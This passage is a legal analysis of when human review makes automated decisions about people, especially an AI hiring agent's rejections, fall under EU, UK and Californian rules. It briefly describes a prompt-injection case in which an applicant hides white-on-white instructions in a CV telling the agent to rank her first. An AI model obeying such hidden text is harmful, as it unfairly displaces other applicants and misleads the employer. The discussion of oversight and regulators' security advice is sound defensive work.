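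The rules set out elements of human involvement, and whether they cover a decision depends on whether a reviewer meets those elements, rather than on the word "substantially" alone. On its own, that word seems to cover more than "solely", since a person could do a little of the work and still have been substantially replaced. A business that wants to stay outside the rules can use the elements as a checklist.

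Criteria written into a rule make compliance easier to plan than an undefined word does, but also easier to fake. A business can give an employee a job description, a training certificate and access to the file, but leave her only five seconds for each case. Californian businesses will therefore need evidence from actual cases, much as Uber did in Amsterdam.

### Platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing apps, applies both to systems that make decisions and to systems that only help people make them. Having an employee sign off on each decision therefore does not take a system outside its scope. The directive takes effect through national legislation, due by 2 December 2026.

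Under this trigger, the drivers in the Uber deactivation case could have shown that the directive covered Uber's fraud software without first finding out what the Risk team did, which was the step they found hardest in 2021. Even if a court accepted that people in Krakow made the decisions, the software would still have supported those decisions.

The quality of human review still matters under a law with a broad trigger. If a national law requires a person to take a particular decision, a platform could still have an employee sign what the software had decided, and a court would again have to examine the employee's work. A platform can also argue that its software does not support a decision at all, for example by describing a fraud score as general information that its staff happen to see. That argument would be hard to defend if an investigation starts only when the score is high.

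### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts a system that does not materially influence decisions. To avoid the Act's high-risk duties, an organisation must show that the software had little influence on the outcome. This is almost the opposite of the test under Article 22, where the organisation must show that a person had real influence.

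A human and an AI system can both have real influence on the same decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often departed from the AI's recommendations, but the recommendations still changed whom they chose. The professionals' involvement was probably meaningful enough to keep those choices outside Article 22 of the GDPR. On the same evidence, an organisation would struggle to claim under the AI Act that the AI had no material influence. A high override rate therefore helps an organisation much less under the AI Act than under the GDPR.

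The exemption gives companies a reason to describe their systems as minor aids, just as many already call their tools "decision support". But the AI Act bars systems that profile people from using the exemption, which excludes the systems most relevant here. A model that estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan is profiling her, so the bank could not avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that an employee makes the final decision. Software that only checks whether a form is complete is more likely to qualify.

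A vendor may then argue that its tool does not do "profiling" because it only summarises a candidate's application without evaluating her. That argument should fail if the summary ranks her strengths or predicts how she would perform.

An organisation must provide human oversight for systems within the high-risk rules, and it cannot escape those rules by claiming that a person was involved. It may still be tempted to do the oversight badly. A company can appoint someone to oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions without that person ever considering a particular applicant. The company may wrongly believe that this oversight also keeps its decisions outside Article 22. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what somebody did in each case.

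These duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, on AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Under the compromise described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. Until then, Article 22 remains a European bank's main legal reason to make its human reviews genuine.

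### The triggers compared

| Law | What triggers it | Human involvement | Likely way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Undefined in the article; regulators require real influence before the decision takes effect | Have an employee sign without reviewing |
| Article 22 as in the Council's June 2026 draft | The same | The same | Use the wider contract exception, then reconsider refusals only in name |
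| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Must be meaningful, taking into account the extent of profiling | Claim a human decision to avoid the safeguards, or make them hard to use |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Must meet the elements in the rules | Meet the elements on paper only |
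| Platform Work Directive | A system that takes or supports decisions | Does not take a system out of scope | Deny that the system supports the decision |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | A listed high-risk use, unless the system has no material influence on decisions; profiling rules out this exemption | A duty to provide oversight | Describe the system as a minor aid, or deny that it profiles people |

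## When an AI agent asks a person to confirm

Most rules on automated decisions assume that software produces a result and a person then acts on it. An AI agent can do both, carrying out a task over several steps with tools such as a database or an email account. To keep some control, many companies add a confirmation step, where the agent pauses and asks a person to approve its next action. If that action is to reject someone, the approval may be the only human contribution to the decision, and it may take only a second.

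### Confirming for oneself and for someone else

Suppose a woman asks her own agent to find a train ticket, and it asks her to approve a €60 purchase. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that organisations make about people, but she is deciding how to spend her own money. Her click therefore usually raises no issue under the article, even if she barely looks at the screen. The ICO's chapter on agents, *Data protection and privacy risks*, describes a similar arrangement in which a person lets an agent buy things up to a set amount and the agent must ask permission to spend more.

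Confirming carelessly can still harm her. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. The train company might also make an automated decision about her, such as refusing to let her pay in instalments. The company would be responsible for that decision, and her click would not make it a human decision.

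But Article 22 may apply when an employee confirms what an agent will do to an applicant, a customer or a worker, because she is approving a decision about someone else. She also has less reason to look closely than the woman buying a ticket, because a mistake usually does her little harm and the person who would object cannot see her screen.

### 500 applications and one button

An employer hiring a warehouse supervisor receives 500 applications and has time to interview 40 people. Its AI agent reads and ranks the applications, drafts 460 rejections and asks a recruiter to confirm them all.

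| Step | What it settles | Who settles it | What the recruiter can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer writes the criteria and sets the number of interviews | What the job requires, and how many people will miss out | People at the employer, before any applications arrive | Everything |
| The agent extracts facts from each application | What experience each applicant appears to have | The agent | Nothing, unless she opens the file |
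| The agent scores each applicant | How suitable each one seems | The agent | Perhaps a score |
| The agent ranks them and draws a line after the 40th | Who gets an interview | The agent, within the employer's limit | Perhaps a list |
| The agent drafts the rejections | What reason each person receives | The agent | Perhaps a sample letter |
| The agent asks for confirmation | Whether the letters go out | The recruiter | The number 460 and a button |

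People make decisions at the start and end of the process, but only the agent compares each applicant with the job. The employer's work on the criteria does not count as human involvement in a particular rejection.

One applicant has run a night shift of 30 people for three years. Her CV gives her job title as "warehouse operative", and she mentions the night shift only in her covering letter. The agent infers her experience from her job title and records that she has never supervised anyone. It then scores her low, ranks her 212th and drafts a rejection letter citing her lack of experience. Every later step is consistent with the first mistake, so nothing on the recruiter's screen looks wrong.

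The AEPD calls these compounding errors and notes that an agent becomes less accurate as a task requires more steps. If an agent handled each of five steps correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, it would get about 95% of applications right, leaving roughly 25 of the 500 applicants with a wrong result.

Applicants can also interfere with each other's results. The AEPD describes attackers who hide instructions for an agent in a document, for example as white text on a white background. An applicant could hide an instruction in her CV telling the agent to rank her first. If it worked, she would take an interview from whoever would otherwise have come 40th, and the recruiter would see only a strong candidate at the top of the list.

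For such reasons the AEPD recommends a security rule of thumb, the "Rule of 2". An agent should do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled material from outside, have access to sensitive information, and take actions automatically. The hiring agent would do all three if it sent the rejections by itself. The AEPD also suggests requiring human approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications. So the employer has a good reason to add a confirmation step before the agent sends the 460 emails.

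But the recruiter can do this security check without knowing anything about the applicants. She might notice that the agent is about to email last year's candidates, or that it has prepared 4,600 rejections instead of 460. Catching these errors is useful, but it does not mean that she has considered whether the night-shift supervisor deserved an interview.

### Three ways to ask the recruiter

Whether the recruiter really considers each rejection before it takes effect depends largely on how the employer designs the confirmation step.

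She confirmed the whole batch with one click, so she did not consider any of the candidates individually. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a draft written for the UK's old version of Article 22, describes a closely similar case. A company uses automatically marked test scores to eliminate half its candidates, and no person considers their overall performance. The ICO calls this unlawful unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has not ruled on a batch confirmation, but under regulators' guidance the 460 rejections are clearly solely automated.

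The employer could instead show the recruiter one applicant at a time, with the agent's short summary and buttons to approve or change the rejection. At 20 seconds each, the 460 rejections would take her about two and a half hours. The records would look much better, with 460 separate approvals, each showing her name and the time.

This design's weakness is that the agent wrote the summaries. The recruiter reads that the night-shift supervisor has "no supervisory experience" and sensibly agrees that someone without it should not get the job. She could catch a contradiction within the summary, such as a rejection for inexperience after a mention of ten years as a manager, but she cannot catch what the agent left out, because the summary gives her no independent way to check the agent's reading of the application.

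Data Protection Report explains that reviewers need information the AI system did not consider, because without it they tend to rely on the system's output. The law firm Edwin Coe reads the ICO's current draft as meaning that confirming an AI's shortlist without seeing the underlying data is not enough human review. Rejections based only on the agent's summaries are therefore probably solely automated. This is an inference, because neither source discusses agent-written summaries of applicants.

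When an AI agent writes the note on each candidate for a director, no person has read the applications. An employer might object that managers have always decided from summaries, such as a human assistant's notes, without reading the applications themselves. But the assistant has read them, and if she considered each candidate and could influence the result, a person took part at that stage.

A better summary would quote the passages it relies on and link to the full application. That helps if the recruiter follows the links, and the software can record whether they do. The employer could also have another agent read the applications and flag disagreements. This might well catch the mistake about the night shift, but it would add human involvement only if a person then looked at the flagged files.

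In the remaining design, the recruiter reads each application and notes her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. She would learn about the night shift from the covering letter, and could then notice that the agent had missed it. Reading 500 applications at four minutes each would take about 33 hours. She should also read them in random order, because a list sorted by rank would reveal the recommendation.

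| | One click for the batch | One click per summary | Application first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's time | Seconds | About 2.5 hours | About 33 hours |
| Can she discover the night shift? | No | Only if the agent mentions it | Yes |
| Is the rejection solely automated? | Yes | Probably | Probably not, if she really reads and can disagree |
| How firm is that conclusion? | Regulators' settled position, with no Court of Justice ruling on such a click | Inference from guidance on what reviewers need to see | Close to regulators' examples of real review, but see *SCHUFA* below |

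Reading first also produces better evidence than the other designs. If the recruiter wrote "reject" before she knew the recommendation, her agreement shows that she reached the same result herself. A specific remark in her notes about an applicant's covering letter would be hard to write without opening the letter, though the notes cannot prove that she read carefully.

### When a vendor runs the agent

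Many employers will rent an AI hiring agent from another company. The agent ranks the applicants, and the employer's recruiter clicks to confirm. This arrangement resembles *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The agent's ranking is likewise complete before the recruiter sees it, so her click cannot make the ranking a human decision. If the employer nearly always follows the ranking, the ranking itself may be the decision that Article 22 restricts.

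Applying *SCHUFA* to a hiring agent is an inference, since the Court ruled only on a credit score, but a fairly small one. Article 22 uses the same words for both, and being rejected for a job affects people significantly, as being refused a loan does. A recruiter who approves a batch may even rely more on the agent's ranking than a lender does on a score, because the lender usually has some information of its own.

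It is less clear which company would be responsible. SCHUFA was a controller with its own data and scoring business. A vendor that handles applications only on the employer's instructions is normally a processor, a company that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. The AEPD considers a company that provides a complete agent as a service to be a processor, to the extent that it handles customers' or citizens' data for the controller's original purpose. If the vendor is a processor, the ranking would legally be the employer's, and the employer would need an exception and owe applicants the safeguards.

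A vendor's role may differ between parts of the work. The ICO looks at who decides what data to train the model on, what the model should predict, and how to test and update it. A vendor that uses applicants' data for something the employer did not ask for is a controller or joint controller for that use. If it trained its next product on the 500 applications, for example, it would be responsible for that training, but not necessarily for the 460 rejections.

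The closest match to *SCHUFA* would be a vendor that keeps its own profiles of jobseekers and sells the same suitability rating to many employers. If the rating played a determining role in employers' decisions, the vendor might need its own exception. Like a credit agency, it could not easily know how each client used the rating.

If the employer runs the agent alone, the employer holds the applications, the ranking and the records of the recruiter's work. The Court of Justice has not settled whether *SCHUFA* applies within a single organisation, although Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has applied it that way. As with the bank that scores its own applicants, the question matters mainly if the recruiter reads every file and then defers to the agent.

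The notes the recruiter makes before seeing the agent's recommendation can show whether she defers to it. Suppose she and the agent each choose 40 people to interview, and 15 of her choices are not on the agent's list. If she replaces all 15 after seeing the recommendation, the ranking has decided every case where they disagreed. If she keeps nine of them, it is much harder to say that the ranking plays a determining role. An employer with only the final list could not tell which had happened.

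| Situation | Likely result | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| An agency sells a credit score and the lender draws strongly on it | The score is the agency's decision | Settled by the Court of Justice |
| A vendor runs the agent on the employer's instructions | The employer is responsible for the ranking and the rejections | Regulators' position on who is the controller; treating the ranking as a decision is an inference from *SCHUFA* |
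| A vendor sells its own ratings of jobseekers | A rating may be the vendor's decision | Inference from *SCHUFA* |
| An employer runs the agent alone | The ranking may be a decision even if a recruiter reviews it | Inference, supported by the Austrian ruling |

Vendors also influence what the recruiter sees. In its recruitment report, the ICO told developers to review how they design and market their tools with regard to meaningful human involvement. A vendor that advertises a batch button as human oversight may lead its clients to think their rejections fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The clients, as controllers, would still be responsible for the mistake.

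### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO and the AEPD both published on AI agents in early 2026. Neither ruled directly on whether clicking to confirm counts as meaningful human involvement, but the AEPD's criteria make it fairly clear that a click alone does not.

The ICO published its report on 8 January, according to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026). In it, the ICO states that an organisation cannot blame an agent for the agent's errors. The organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal data, even if it cannot fully control the agent, because it chose to deploy the agent and accepted the risk.

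An organisation whose agents make decisions about people should consider how those decisions affect them, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest a decision, and how a person can meaningfully intervene. The last point is the most relevant to the hiring agent, but the ICO does not say what the person would have to do. It warns that people may have less opportunity to step in because agents take so many actions and decisions on the way to a goal. Organisations may also struggle to monitor a growing number of agents and come to rely on other agents to supervise them.

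In a plan published in May, the ICO (2026) listed its code of practice and dedicated guidance on AI agents among its work for 2026/27. Until it publishes something more specific, a UK employer has to apply the draft guidance on automated decisions to its agent.

The AEPD's guidance of February 2026 is more detailed. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD's position is that whether Article 22 applies depends on a decision's effects and the degree of meaningful human intervention, not on whether the technology is autonomous. The AEPD's example is an agent that follows events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. The agent may work without human involvement, but it makes no decision that Article 22 covers. The hiring agent's summaries are different because they lead to a rejection.

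The AEPD's criteria for effective supervision are largely the ones it already applied to other automated decisions, and they include having enough time for each decision. A recruiter who confirms 460 rejections with one button has not had time to consider each one. The AEPD also suggests having two people check decisions that could seriously affect someone's rights, but this would not help if both approved the same batch without reading it.

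Like Green, the AEPD warns against shifting the blame to the human supervisor when a system fails. It accepts that supervisors should have clear responsibilities, within limits, but says these do not replace the controller's own duty of care.

The AEPD's passage on Article 22 helps an employer judge whether the recruiter's review is real. But the passage does not discuss *SCHUFA*, so it does not help the employer judge whether the agent's ranking could count as a decision even if the review is real.

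### How often people approve agents' requests

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are probably harmless, so these rates alone do not show that users had stopped reading. To check whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but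 only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with this check as the default, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Both are reasons for some caution about the size of the gap, but manual approval caught only 13.6% of the commands, so careful users would have to behave very differently from the testers for it to work well.

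Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may think more about plans because these are rarer and more substantial than single commands. An employer could similarly have the recruiter approve the agent's criteria and method before it reads any applications. She might give that more thought than the 200th rejection, and might ask whether the agent will read covering letters. But this approval, like setting the criteria, would not count as involvement in any particular rejection.

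Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight does not require approving every action, as long as a person can step in when it matters.

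That may be sensible for software, where a programmer can often undo a mistake later, but it fits Article 22 poorly. A recruiter who watches the agent work and interrupts when something looks odd may prevent a disaster, but she has still not considered the people whose rejections looked normal. If the employer replaces her click with a better automated check, the decisions might be more accurate, but they would remain solely automated.

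None of these figures measures decisions about people. The permission requests come from coding, and software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample from early 2026. In that sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, but Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work afterwards. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The hiring agent's rejections would be in this group.

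Recruiters may be more careful with a person's application than testers were with a command, or they may be less careful because a wrong rejection rarely causes visible damage. The figures are still a reason for an employer to test its own recruiters. In the design with one click per summary, a recruiter would receive 460 requests, more than nine times the number after which Anthropic's testers missed almost everything.

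Employers should also check that the agent will ask for confirmation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent for recruitment may need to change the agent's settings if it wants a person to approve rejections before they go out.

### Treating the rejections as automated

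The employer can accept that the agent, rather than the recruiter, rejected 460 people, and meet the conditions for solely automated decisions. Those conditions are much harder to meet in the EU than in the UK.

Unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies, an EU employer has to have someone read the applications. The employer could argue that automation is necessary for entering into an employment contract, but the Working Party's example involves tens of thousands of applications. One recruiter could read 500 in about a week, so this employer would have a weak case under the present text. The case would be stronger if the wider contract exception in the Digital Omnibus became law. Explicit consent is possible in theory, but applicants would have a free choice only if a person read the applications of those who refused and they were not disadvantaged for refusing. Few private employers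 will be covered by a law that authorises their hiring agent.

A UK employer has more freedom because the reform allows it to rely on its legitimate interests for automated decisions that use no special category data (DLA Piper, 2026). However, a hiring agent reads covering letters, where applicants may mention an illness to explain a gap in their CV or describe their work for a trade union. The ICO warns that agents may also infer such information even when their goal does not seem to require it. An employer that relies on legitimate interests should remove sensitive details before the agent reads the applications, or restrict what the agent can infer and use, because the stricter rules may otherwise apply.

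The employer must also tell applicants about the automated decision. Under the ICO's older recruitment guidance, the employer should explain what information it uses and why, how the system selects or rejects people, what could go wrong, and how to challenge the result.

Explaining an agent's decision may be harder than explaining a fixed scoring formula. The AEPD points out that, without proper controls, small differences can lead an agent to take different steps each time it runs. If the employer runs the agent again after a complaint, the night-shift supervisor might come 95th instead of 212th. To explain the original result, the employer would need records of what the agent read, which tools and settings it used, and what it produced at each stage. Those records would contain personal data, so the employer would have to protect them and delete them on time.

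Human intervention for applicants who object will probably take more staff time than any other part of running the system. Suppose each request takes half an hour. If 5% of the 460 rejected applicants ask, the employer spends 11.5 hours on 23 cases, about a third of the time it would take to read every application first. If more than about one in seven asks, reading every application first takes less time. The person who handles a request must read the application itself, because someone who rereads only the agent's summary will repeat the agent's mistake.

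The ICO illustrates the safeguard with a financial firm that receives 20,000 applications for graduate jobs. Its software removes applicants who do not meet the minimum criteria and is 99.9% accurate, so the ICO expects it to reject about 20 suitable candidates by mistake. The firm tells all applicants what the software checks, and anyone who meets the criteria can challenge a rejection. The firm must correct mistakes quickly enough that candidates do not unfairly lose their place.

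This safeguard works best where candidates can recognise an error themselves. Someone with the required degree knows that a rejection for lacking one is wrong. But the hiring agent mostly ranks people against each other, and an applicant cannot tell whether she should have come 38th instead of 52nd. The night-shift supervisor's letter gives a reason that she knows is false. A standard rejection would have given her much less basis for a challenge. For the safeguard to be of much use, the employer would therefore have to give specific reasons and keep a few interview places open for people whose challenges succeed.

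A recruiter might also open some applications and reject others with only a click. The ICO's draft guidance covers a similar problem, where a type of decision seriously affects only some people. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who is affected. An employer that cannot show which rejections received a real review could sensibly do the same. In the UK, that would cover the rejections nobody reviewed, but in the EU the employer would still need an exception for them.

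The employer can keep the confirmation step even if it treats the rejections as automated, because the recruiter may notice that the agent is about to email the wrong people. But the employer still has to tell the 460 applicants that software rejected them, and have someone read the application of anyone who objects.
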